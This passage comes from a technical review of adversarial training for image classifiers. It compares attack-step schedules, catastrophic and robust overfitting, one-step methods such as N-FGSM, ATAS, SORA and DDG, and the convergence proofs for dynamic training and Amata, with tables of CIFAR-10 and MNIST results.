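| ε warm-up, 20 epochs | 82.78% | 53.62% | 48.48% | 86.73% | 55.65% | 51.70% |

Early-stopped attacks raised clean accuracy by two to four points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about two to three. Most of this loss did not show up under PGD-10. On the WideResNet with τ rising at epochs 60 and 100, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points under PGD-10 but by 2.4 under AutoAttack. Without AutoAttack, researchers could easily have concluded that stopping attacks early barely reduced robustness.

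This result is evidence against FAT, but it doesn't show what happens when only the early attacks are weak. If τ started at zero, as in FAT, it never rose above 2, so most attacks that fooled the network were still cut short in the final epochs. Those shortened late attacks could have caused the loss of robustness.

The ε warm-up runs are a better test, because they ended with at least 90 epochs at the full budget. If large early perturbations did lasting damage, warm-up should have helped, but AutoAttack accuracy was 0.03 to 0.49 points lower with warm-up in all six runs. Differences this small may be noise. When Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet with TRADES five times at each of two almost identical budgets, the standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.24 points. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start made no clear difference either.

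Warm-up is evidence only against the simpler idea that large, high-loss perturbations damage a network early in training. Wang's group blamed examples that were too well converged, and warm-up does not remove those, because ten attack steps can still converge well within the smaller ε. Vision transformers may also respond differently to ε warm-up, as a later section explains.

Pang's study also shows that other settings can easily produce a false result. Weight decay pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every update. On a WideResNet, plain PGD training reached 46.43% accuracy under AutoAttack with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 and 52.19% with 0.0005. These differences are larger than almost every effect the papers in this section attribute to early attacks. Lower weight decay also made robust overfitting start earlier, which favours any method that shortens the adversarial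 part of training.

Gupta's group used a weight decay of 0.0002, and their best clean-start WideResNet reached 53.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Pang's plain PGD training used 0.0005 and reached 56.60% on a similar network, under PGD-10 with five restarts. The clean start might therefore offer no benefit over a well-tuned baseline.

FAT's score on the AutoAttack leaderboard has a similar problem. Its WideResNet reached 53.51%, slightly above the original TRADES model's 53.08%. But Pang's group retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 and averaged 53.94%, and also got higher clean accuracy than the FAT model.

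### Ordinary training first

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, also tested starting with unaltered images, this time measuring robustness with AutoAttack. They compared 20 epochs on unaltered images followed by 80 epochs of PGD-20 training with 100 epochs of PGD-20 training. After the switch to PGD-20, robust accuracy rose steeply within about five epochs. They suggest that ordinary training first gives the network useful features, such as edges and textures, which adversarial training can then make robust.

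The study also tested curriculum training. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 throughout | 71.03% | 41.01% | 35.70% |
| Clean images first | 72.41% | 41.17% | 36.57% |
| Curriculum training | 73.02% | 40.65% | 34.61% |

Curriculum training raised clean accuracy by two points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point. Pang's group found the same trade-off with early-stopped attacks. This result does not support the original claim that a curriculum improves robustness.

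The clean start raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.87 points here. In the paper's two other CIFAR-10 comparisons of the same methods, the differences were +0.45 and −0.02 points. The result for plain PGD-20 training varied by 0.55 points across the three CIFAR-10 comparisons. The clean start lowered accuracy under attack by 0.40 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.25 on MNIST. It improved clean accuracy every time, though only slightly on MNIST.

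On a ResNet-50, an ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an adversarial one took 123.85 seconds, so replacing the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones cut total training time by 17%.

Replacing more of the adversarial epochs eventually reduced robustness:

| Epochs of ordinary training, out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
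| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

With up to 30 epochs of ordinary training, robust accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline, as one would expect if the early attacks were wasteful but not harmful. The limit is lower than in the kernel study, where the network could train on clean images for 140 of 200 epochs. In Wang and Liu's runs, the learning rate fell smoothly from the start, to about a third of its initial value by epoch 60. Switching late to adversarial training therefore left the network fewer epochs and smaller updates to learn robustness.

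The study's main limitation is its weak baselines. PGD training of a ResNet-18 reached about 36% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% in Pang's experiments. TRADES scored only 19.61%, which the clean start raised to 21.91%. The optimiser may be partly responsible, because Wang, Liu and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's updates. Switching to Adam had lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of Pang's ResNet-18 by 4.5 points. They also used ResNets designed for ImageNet and changed only the final layer, so the networks shrink a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8 before their main layers. A clean start may improve a poorly tuned run without improving a good one.

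The group also trained a small vision transformer, starting from weights that another group had trained on unlabelled images. The clean start also gave better final results for this model, although robustness took about ten epochs to rise after the switch, instead of five. The transformer had already learned general image features, so the need to learn edges and textures first probably doesn't explain the result. The clean epochs may instead have helped it adapt to CIFAR-10.

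The paper's theoretical argument also has a gap. It bounds the final network's error by the average error over all rounds of training, plus a term for how much the training data change between rounds. This assumes that the error in the last round is no higher than the average. The assumption is probably false when training starts on clean images, because the error is much higher on the attacked images used in later rounds.

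### A test that would separate waste from harm

None of these experiments changes only the strength of the early attacks. Runs that start with weak attacks also take fewer attack steps in total, so they may be more robust just because they overfit less. A shorter attack often uses larger steps, which can make it stronger or weaker regardless of the step count. The learning rate determines how much the network can still adapt after the attack strength changes. The choice of checkpoint can change the size of the effect or reverse it, as it did on Gupta's ResNet-50. Testing with PGD alone can miss a drop in robustness of two points or more.

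A better experiment would start from Pang's tuned baseline and vary 20 epochs at a time, well before the learning rate falls:

| Run | Epochs 1–20 | Epochs 41–60 | All other epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | PGD-10 | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |
| Weak early | PGD-2, steps of 10/255 | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |
| Weak in the middle | PGD-10 | PGD-2, steps of 10/255 | PGD-10 |
| Large steps early | PGD-10, steps of 10/255 | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |
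| Late start | No training | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |

PGD-10 would use steps of 2/255 except where the table gives a step size, so every attack could cross the allowed range. All runs would share the same network, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. A separate set of validation images would be used to choose the checkpoint, and AutoAttack would provide the final score. With five seeds per run and a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.15 points, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of half a point.

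If strong early attacks do harm, the run with weak early attacks should beat both the strong run and the run with weak attacks in the middle. If both weak runs beat the strong one by the same amount, the benefit comes from less PGD training overall, and its timing does not matter. If large early steps alone match the weak start, step size is the likely cause. If the strong run and the weak start score the same, the extra early steps wasted compute but did no harm. If the late start matches the strong run, the network did not need those 20 epochs. The experiment is worth repeating at 16/255, where ordinary PGD training already works poorly and harm is most plausible.

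## What goes wrong when the attack stays too weak

A network trained with a one-step attack can grow more robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all of its robustness within about one epoch. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, occurs in both convolutional networks and vision transformers (covered in a later section). Accuracy under the training attack rises during the collapse, so a researcher who tracks only that accuracy would think the network is improving. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using a one-step attack with a random start and a step size of 10/255. The trained network's accuracy was 78.58% on unaltered test images, 99.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

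*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines the problem as overfitting to the weaker attack. Accuracy under that attack jumps on both training and test images, while accuracy under a stronger attack drops on both, so the problem is not that the network has memorised its training images.

### How one step misses the worst case

FGSM works when the loss is close to a straight line within the budget. As an example of what happens otherwise, suppose an attack can make one pixel up to eight levels brighter, and that brightening it by d levels gives the loss

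$$L(d) = 1 + 0.7d - 0.1d^2, \qquad 0 \le d \le 8$$

| Levels brighter | Slope of the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The slope of the loss at the original image is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full eight levels. This passes the peak at 3.5 levels and ends in a dip where the loss is lower than on the original image. Two steps of two levels end at 4, close to the peak. Two steps of four levels would fail, because the slope at 4 is slightly negative and the second step would return the pixel to its original value.

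FOSC detects this failure. At d = 8 the gradient points back into the budget, so FOSC takes the largest value possible for a gradient of that size.

Training on the image at d = 8 lowers the loss there and does nothing about the peak. A two-step attack would have put the training image near the peak, and the weight update would have lowered it. Over a training run, the collapse probably develops like this:

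1. The loss is nearly straight at first, so one step finds an image close to the worst case.
2. The loss bends as the network learns, and on some images the step passes the peak.
3. Those images now have a low training loss, which favours weights that keep the bend.
4. The bend deepens and spreads to other images, until one large step rarely fools the network and several small ones nearly always do.

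Researchers have found such dips in real networks. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high for 6/255. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) plotted the average loss during a collapse for the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients. The loss was highest in the middle of the budget, not at the edge.

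A one-step attack can also fail without a dip. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with a single step of DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the image that far. Robustness collapsed again, but larger changes remained more effective than small ones. The attack failed because its changes had become too small.

### Why the loss bends

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but jumped at the collapse under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. Some increase in curvature therefore seems to be a normal part of becoming robust, and the one-step attack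 fails to limit it.

According to the group, a robust network has to combine easy-to-learn features with harder ones, and this requires a more sharply curved function. Once the function is too curved for FGSM to work, training no longer encourages the network to use the harder features, and it stops using them.

In one experiment, researchers added to each CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern that identified its class. FGSM training on CIFAR-10 normally does not collapse with a perturbation budget of 6/255. It also did not collapse when the pattern was much weaker or much stronger than the budget, but with a pattern of strength 8/255 it collapsed around epoch 8. The network used both the pattern and the photograph before the collapse, and only the pattern afterwards. When the researchers removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, the curvature stayed low and no run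 collapsed.

The researchers caused the collapse by changing the data, which is better evidence than a correlation. The evidence is less complete for ordinary photographs. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0% at a budget of 8/255, but accuracy stayed at 0.0% at 16/255.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data so that a network responds to it instead of to the picture. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, they argue that the one-step perturbations act as this pattern and that the network develops a separate pathway for recognising them. In their plots of one run, the perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct at epoch 5 but overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse,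 so any signal that identifies the class must be a small part of the perturbation.

The group then added a term to the loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. The run no longer collapsed, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76% instead of 0.00%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped briefly, but the collapse returned. That fits both accounts, since fine-tuning changes the weights but not the weak attack used in training.

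### How many steps prevent the collapse

Wang, Song and colleagues compared training with one, two, four and eight attack steps at a perturbation budget ε of 8/255. They used step sizes of ε/2 for the two-step attack and ε/4 for the longer ones. On CIFAR-10, the one-step run's accuracy under PGD-7 fell to almost zero at epoch 19, and the same thing happened on CIFAR-100. None of the other runs collapsed, and more steps gave higher robust accuracy.

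Two steps are not always enough, however. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) also trained with two steps of ε/2, and their networks collapsed at larger budgets. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw one-step training collapse around epoch 13, and the run with the gradient surge described earlier collapsed at epoch 23. Because the timing varies, it isn't safe to copy the epoch of the first increase in steps from someone else's run.

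Wang, Song and colleagues used their result to design a cycle of three epochs:

1. Train on clean images blended in pairs, together with their labels (a technique called mixup).
2. Train with a random start and one attack step of 10/255.
3. Train with K attack steps.

These epochs need 1, 2 and K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, so the average is 2 with K = 2, the same as one-step training, and 3 with K = 5, the same as PGD-2. In a second version, K increases after each third of the run. The table gives results for 60-epoch runs on CIFAR-10.

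| Training method | Pairs of passes per batch | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 2 | 78.58% | 0.00% | 123 |
| Cycle, K = 2 | 2 | 87.33% | 41.36% | 123 |
| Cycle, K = 1, then 2, then 3 | 2 | 87.38% | 42.37% | 123 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 87.72% | 41.87% | 179 |
| Cycle, K = 5 | 3 | 86.23% | 43.71% | 182 |
| Cycle, K = 2, then 5, then 8 | 3 | 84.79% | 45.68% | 183 |
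| PGD-7 | 8 | 84.76% | 46.88% | 464 |

The group compared a growing number of steps with a fixed number, using the same total computation for both and testing with AutoAttack. The Amata experiments lacked this comparison. Across two settings of K, two datasets and two learning-rate schedules, the growing version was more robust in seven of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and less robust by 0.4 points in the other. The paper also reports that increasing K from 2 to 8 worked better than keeping it at 8, even though keeping it at 8 takes a third more computation.

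The paper reports no repeated runs, and the largest gain came with a 1.4-point loss in clean accuracy. Mixup explains part of the advantage over PGD-2, because robustness was lower when the researchers used ordinary clean images in the first epoch of each cycle. The comparison between fixed and growing K is still fair in this respect, since both versions used mixup.

### The gradient as a warning

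The sum of gradient magnitudes, l_X, can warn of a collapse because the gradients grow so much. De Jorge and colleagues found that they increased by several orders of magnitude after one-step training collapsed, but stayed small under PGD-10. Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned the surge into a stopping rule. At epoch t, they compute the average change in l_X over the last m epochs,

$$R^t = \frac{l_X^t - l_X^{t-m}}{m}$$

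and stop training when R^t exceeds γR^{t−1}. They used m = 2 and γ = 1.5, so training stops when the growth rate rises by more than half in one epoch. The formula has a flaw when l_X is falling. If R goes from −10 to −12, the rule stops a healthy run, because −12 is greater than −15. Requiring R to be positive would fix this.

In the five-seed comparison described earlier, the gradient rule did 1.3 points better than stopping based on PGD tests, but this lead is uncertain because the PGD-based results varied by more than that between seeds. Clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the gradient rule (73.33% against 75.86%), perhaps because it stopped the runs earlier.

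Both rules also left the networks undertrained. The same group's short one-step runs, which did not collapse, were at least two points more robust and took 5.6 minutes, compared with 16.2 for the runs with the gradient rule. A warning is probably more useful for deciding when to strengthen the attack, as M-DEAT does, than for deciding when to stop training. l_X may come too late for this, because it is summed over a whole epoch and a collapse can take less than one. SORA compares gradient directions batch by batch, so it reacts sooner.

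PGD tests during training can miss a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their class patterns to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained with FGSM at 4/255. After the collapse, PGD failed to find adversarial examples but AutoAttack found them, apparently because the curvature that made FGSM ineffective also made PGD ineffective.

### Making one step enough

If one-step training fails because the step is badly placed, placing it better might make further steps unnecessary. N-FGSM, the method in *Make Some Noise*, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each colour value and then takes an FGSM step of ε. It doesn't clip the result back into the budget, so when ε is 8/255, each colour value in a training image can differ from the original by up to 24/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli independently removed the clipping from one-step training with a random start. Accuracy under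 PGD rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest budget they could use without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

These results count against the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start helps by making perturbations smaller. N-FGSM produces larger perturbations than ordinary one-step training, yet it is more stable. The noise still has to suit the step size. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD, while a step of 1.5ε led to a collapse.

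Another approach is to shorten the step only for images where a long step risks collapse. Huang and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 sorted by gradient size. As they lengthened the step, training collapsed first on the images with large gradients. Their method, ATAS, gives each image a step inversely proportional to a running average of its gradient size, and starts the attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch. When they combined the adaptive steps with an ordinary random start, a WideResNet trained without collapsing at an average step of 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 step it replaced.

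On a ResNet-18, ATAS reached 45.38% accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.30 hours of training, while PGD-10 reached 45.97% after 1.23 hours. On a WideResNet, the gap grew to 2.6 points (48.72% against 51.27%). De Jorge and colleagues also found that PGD-10's lead over N-FGSM grew with the perturbation budget.

#### Error amplification

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to images on which the network has low confidence in the correct class. They split each batch into four groups by confidence and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when high-confidence images received the larger budget, but tended to collapse when low-confidence images did, most of which were already misclassified. This agrees with the ATAS result, because the cross-entropy gradient tends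 to grow as confidence in the correct class falls.

Their remedy, DDG, gives each image a perturbation budget between 4/255 and 12/255, with the smallest budgets for the images the model is least confident about. It also adjusts the labels and adds a smoothing term to the loss. The table compares DDG with other methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. TDAT is an earlier one-step method that softens the labels, and FGSM-PGK reuses information from earlier perturbations. MART, the loss that emphasises misclassified images, uses ten steps in this comparison.

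| Training method | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 1 | 83.69% | 47.66% | 42.80% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.35% | 49.83% | 44.54% |
| TDAT | 1 | 82.46% | 56.36% | 48.06% |
| FGSM-PGK | 1 | 81.52% | 56.14% | 48.94% |
| DDG | 1 | 82.67% | 60.44% | 48.08% |
| MART | 10 | 82.03% | 54.83% | 47.74% |

DDG beat TDAT by 4.1 points under PGD-10 but by only 0.02 under AutoAttack, so its apparent gain in robustness comes from the easier test. Even so, the table is good evidence that one attack step can be enough at 8/255. Pang's group got 48.51% under AutoAttack by training a ResNet-18 with well-tuned PGD-10, using the same number of epochs, learning-rate cuts and weight decay. Three of the one-step methods came within half a point of that figure. However, they all add something to plain one-step training, and the same additions might also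 improve PGD training.

#### Estimating the curve from two gradients

SORA uses the change in gradient to estimate where the peak is. Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, p the sign of each of its entries, and g′ the gradient after a step of α₀ in direction p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after the step. If the loss is quadratic, the slope keeps falling at the same rate and reaches zero at

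$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - (p \cdot g')/\|g\|_1}$$

In the one-pixel example, the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over two levels. The formula gives a step of 2/(1 − 0.3/0.7) = 3.5 levels, which reaches the peak exactly. If the slope doesn't fall at all, SORA uses its maximum step, 2ε.

To avoid extra passes, SORA averages the slope ratio over past batches and applies the resulting step size to the next batch. Because the estimate is averaged over many images, SORA cannot correct the step for a single image whose loss curves unusually sharply. It also gives each colour value a random step between zero and α*.

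The adaptive step size matters most on difficult data. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset on which N-FGSM and another one-step method failed, removing the adaptive step size lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random sampling lowered it by only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 57.26% on clean images, compared with 15.52% and 49.38% for N-FGSM.

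### Robust overfitting and late attack steps

Robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images, is a separate problem from collapse, and a strong training attack does not prevent it. When De Jorge and colleagues trained with N-FGSM on a longer schedule, the network never collapsed, but its accuracy under attack became higher on training images than on test images, and its final checkpoint was less robust than its best one.

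Training with ten attack steps can even end with a less robust model than training with one. In the error-amplification study, ten-step MART scored 15.53% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint on Tiny ImageNet but 9.26% at its last, while one-step training with a random start scored 13.09% at both. The ResNet-18 in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), described earlier, also lost robustness during training despite using ten steps.

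Adding steps late can repair a catastrophic collapse, as the safeguard used by Li and colleagues did, but there is little sign that it cures robust overfitting. Wang, Song and colleagues repeated their experiments with 200 epochs and three learning-rate cuts instead of 60 epochs and a cyclic learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the longer runs were much less robust under AutoAttack:

| Training method | 60 epochs | 200 epochs | Loss (points) |
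|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 41.87% | 33.61% | 8.3 |
| PGD-7 | 46.88% | 37.89% | 9.0 |
| Cycle, K = 5 | 43.71% | 35.53% | 8.2 |
| Cycle, K = 2, then 5, then 8 | 45.68% | 36.19% | 9.5 |

Robust overfitting is the likely cause, since the PGD-7 network's clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The paper does not report robust accuracy on the training images, which would confirm this. The schedule that ended with eight steps lost slightly more than the one that stayed at five, so the late increase gave no protection. Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under attack is a more direct remedy, and it works with any step schedule.

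## What the convergence proofs guarantee

Dynamic training and Amata each come with a proof that training converges, meaning that the gradient of the robust training loss becomes small. This loss is the average over the training images when the attack finds the exact worst case for each one. Neither proof covers test images, and neither gives a reason to add attack steps during training instead of keeping their number fixed.

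### The theorem for dynamic training

Let L_S be the robust training loss, and let G be the squared length of its gradient, averaged over all the weight updates in a run. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected value of G:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] \;\le\; 4\sigma\,(L\Delta/T)^{1/2} \;+\; 2\,(\delta/\mu)\,L_{\theta x}^2$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Number of weight updates |
| Δ | Robust training loss at the start, minus its lowest possible value |
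| σ² | Upper limit on the variance of the gradient between batches |
| L | How fast the gradient of L_S can change as the weights change |
| δ | Largest FOSC that the attack leaves on any training image |
| L_θx | How fast the weight gradient can change as the image changes |
| μ | Minimum downward curvature of the loss as the image changes |

The first term comes from training on random batches, and quadrupling the number of updates halves it. The second term comes from imprecise attacks, and further training does not reduce it. The theorem assumes a constant learning rate of √(Δ/(TLσ²)) and at least ΔL/σ² updates.

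The proof has three steps. Let x̂ be the image the attack returns, x* the worst case, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

1. If the loss curves downward everywhere by at least μ, then μ‖x̂ − x*‖² is at most ⟨x* − x̂, g(x̂) − g(x*)⟩. The part with g(x̂) is at most δ, by the definition of FOSC. The part with g(x*) adds nothing, because no allowed change can improve on the worst case. The distance from x̂ to x* is therefore at most √(δ/μ).
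2. Training on x̂ instead of x* changes the weight gradient by at most L_θx times that distance.
3. With learning rate η, one update changes the robust loss on average by at most −(η/2)‖∇L_S‖² + ηL²_θx δ/μ + Lη²σ². Adding this up over T updates and dividing by ηT/2 gives the theorem.

The one-pixel loss from the discussion of catastrophic overfitting, 1 + 0.7d − 0.1d², illustrates the first step. Its downward curvature is 0.2 everywhere, and it peaks at 3.5 levels. If an attack stops at 4 levels, the slope there is −0.1 and the attack could still move back four levels, so its FOSC is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. By the proof, it is then at most √(0.4/0.2) ≈ 1.4 levels from the peak, and the true distance is 0.5. FGSM stops at 8 levels with a FOSC of 7.2, so the limit is 6 levels, and the true distance is 4.5.

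### The assumption of a single peak

The first step assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the image throughout the budget, meaning that it bends downward in every direction at every point and so has only one peak there. This assumption rules out poor local maxima. Without it, an attack could stop at a low peak with a FOSC of zero, and the proof would wrongly imply that the attack had found the exact worst case.

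Networks built from ReLU units can't satisfy the assumption. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the network divides the space of images into small regions, and within each one its output scores are linear functions of the pixels. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so inside each region the loss is linear or curves upward, while the theorem requires it to curve downward. The loss can still peak at the boundaries between regions. Wang's group acknowledges that ReLU networks also break the smoothness assumptions, and argues that very wide networks come close to satisfying them.

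The argument given for concavity relies on work on distributionally robust optimisation, where a large enough penalty on the size of the perturbation can make the problem concave. Ordinary adversarial training uses a hard limit on the perturbation instead of a penalty, so the argument doesn't apply there.

The bound's second term also grows without limit as μ approaches zero and the loss becomes nearly linear, even though a linear loss is the easiest case for an attack and FGSM solves it exactly.

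### What the theorem implies for a schedule

The theorem uses one value of δ for the whole run, while dynamic training lowers its FOSC limit c_t after every epoch. This turns out not to matter, because δ enters the third step of the proof separately at each update. It can take a different value each time, and with a constant learning rate the δ in the final bound becomes the average over the run. For dynamic training on CIFAR-10, with c_max = 0.5, T′ = 100 and 120 epochs, that average is

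$$\frac{1}{120}\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.5\Big(1-\frac{t}{100}\Big) = \frac{25.25}{120} \approx 0.21$$

This is an optimistic figure, because an attack that uses all ten steps can still end with its FOSC above the limit.

The learning rate wasn't constant in the actual runs either. It fell to a tenth of its initial value at epoch 60 and to a hundredth at epoch 100. The same proof then bounds an average that weights each epoch by its learning rate, so the early epochs dominate both sides of the bound. The table compares four possible schedules under both kinds of average.

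| FOSC limit during training | Average δ, constant learning rate | Average δ, weighted by the actual learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic training, from 0.5 down to 0 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| The same limits in reverse order | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

Only the second term of the bound depends on the attack, so the bound is lowest when every attack is exact from the first epoch. With a constant learning rate, the order of weak and strong attacks doesn't affect the bound. With the learning rate that Wang's group used, weak early attacks give a higher bound than weak late ones. A reversed schedule still might not train a better network, because the true gradient may be far below the bound. The theorem allows attacks to become more precise during training, but with a higher bound, and it gives no reason to prefer such a schedule, so the case for weak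 early attacks has to rest on experiments.

### Amata's control argument

Ye and colleagues adapt the same proof to Amata. They define δ as the distance between the attacked image and the worst case, and their second term is 5L²_θx δ². They never calculate δ from the number of attack steps or the step size, so their theorem applies equally to Amata, to PGD-10 and to a fixed two-step attack.

Their argument for adding steps comes from optimal control, the mathematics of choosing settings over time so as to minimise a total cost. The cost here is the final robust loss plus a charge of γ for every attack step. A result called Pontryagin's maximum principle gives a condition that the best settings must meet at every moment. Nobody can solve the resulting equations for a real network, so Ye's group solved them for a model with one weight θ and one input x:

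$$\ell(\theta, x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

The unaltered input is x = 0, and the attack may change it to any number. The loss is highest at x = θ, where the second term vanishes. The robust loss is therefore θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. Ordinary training would end at θ ≈ ±0.64 instead.

The attack is gradient ascent without the sign function or the projection. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to x = θ by 1 − 2α/(θ² + 1). As in Amata, the total distance Kα is fixed at τ. The solution is

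$$\alpha_t^* = \frac{\theta_t^2+1}{2}, \qquad K_t^* = \frac{\tau}{\alpha_t^*} = \frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2e^{-2t}+1}$$

As θ shrinks towards zero, the loss curves more sharply in x, so the best step size falls and the number of steps rises. The table gives the values for a starting weight of 2 and τ = 10.

| Training time t | Weight θ | Best step size | Attack steps K | Steps that change x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
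| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 13.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 1 |

The last column undermines the argument for adding steps. At the best step size, the factor 1 − 2α/(θ² + 1) is exactly zero, so the first step reaches the worst case and the rest don't move x. K rises only because Ye's group fixed the product Kα. With K free to vary, one step would have worked as well as 20 and used less compute. The example does support shrinking the step size during training.

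Whether the schedule increases or decreases the number of attack steps also depends on the loss. Multiplying (x − θ)² by θ² + 1, instead of dividing by it, leaves the robust loss at θ²/2. The loss then becomes flatter in x as training proceeds, and the same calculation gives K = 2τ(θ² + 1), which falls from 100 to 20 with the numbers above.

Ye and colleagues chose a loss that gets steeper because they had seen this happen in a real network. In their plots for one MNIST run, the loss surface was smooth at epoch 1 and sharper by epoch 4. At epochs 8 and 10, a two-step attack reached a much lower loss than a 40-step attack. But every attack in these plots used steps of 0.01, so the two-step attack could move an input by at most 0.02, out of a budget of 0.3, and would have been weak on a smooth surface too.

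### Testing the optimality criterion on MNIST

The group also derived a number, C, that is supposed to measure how far a schedule is from optimal. Each attack setting's score is the squared length of the weight gradient on the attacked images, minus γ times the number of steps. C is the best score any allowed setting could reach at that moment, minus the score of the setting in use, so it is zero if no other setting would score higher.

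C is a rough approximation of the control problem. It covers only the next short interval and uses a large weight gradient as a sign of a good attack. Ye and colleagues describe the derivation as largely heuristic. Even the exact condition is only necessary, so a schedule could meet it without being the best.

They calculated C for the MNIST runs described earlier, with γ = 0.04 and a search algorithm to find the best available setting.

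| Training attack | C | Robust accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amata, 5 to 40 steps | 0.54 | 91.47% | 698 |
| Amata, 10 to 40 steps | 0.68 | 91.46% | 760 |
| PGD-40 | 1.20 | 90.56% | 1,086 |
| PGD-20 | 1.52 | 85.23% | 567 |
| PGD-10 | 7.82 | 68.07% | 308 |

C ranks the five runs in the same order as robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence for C than it seems, because PGD-10 and PGD-20 had too few steps to use the full budget, so almost any measure of attack strength would rank them last.

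Amata's advantage over PGD-40 comes almost entirely from the penalty on steps. Amata with 5 to 40 steps averages about 22.5 steps, 17.5 fewer than PGD-40. At 0.04 per step, its penalty is 0.70 lower, and its C differs from PGD-40's by 0.66. If C is an average over the run, the two attacks produced weight gradients of about the same size, and Amata scored better because it used fewer steps. A fixed attack with 22 larger steps might have scored just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

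### Attacks on a network that has not started training

Some proofs avoid the concavity assumption by studying a simpler network. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses gradient ascent on the input of a two-layer network with random weights and squared-error loss. The budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel. The paper proves that, with high probability, the attack gets close to a local maximum on the edge of the budget. The gradient doesn't vanish inside the budget, so the attack keeps moving outwards, and the edge has no saddle points where it could get stuck.

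With step size η, the attack is guaranteed to come within about η^(1/2) of the maximum after on the order of η⁻² steps. Halving that distance requires dividing the step size by four, which multiplies the number of steps by 16. The guarantee also requires a small budget and an extremely wide network. For inputs with d entries, the hidden layer needs on the order of d^(5/2) units, or roughly half a billion for a CIFAR-10 image before any constant factor.

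The result fits the low FOSC values that Wang's group measured early in training, when attacks converge easily. However, it covers only the random starting weights. Justifying added steps would also require evidence that the attack gets harder as the network learns, and by how much.

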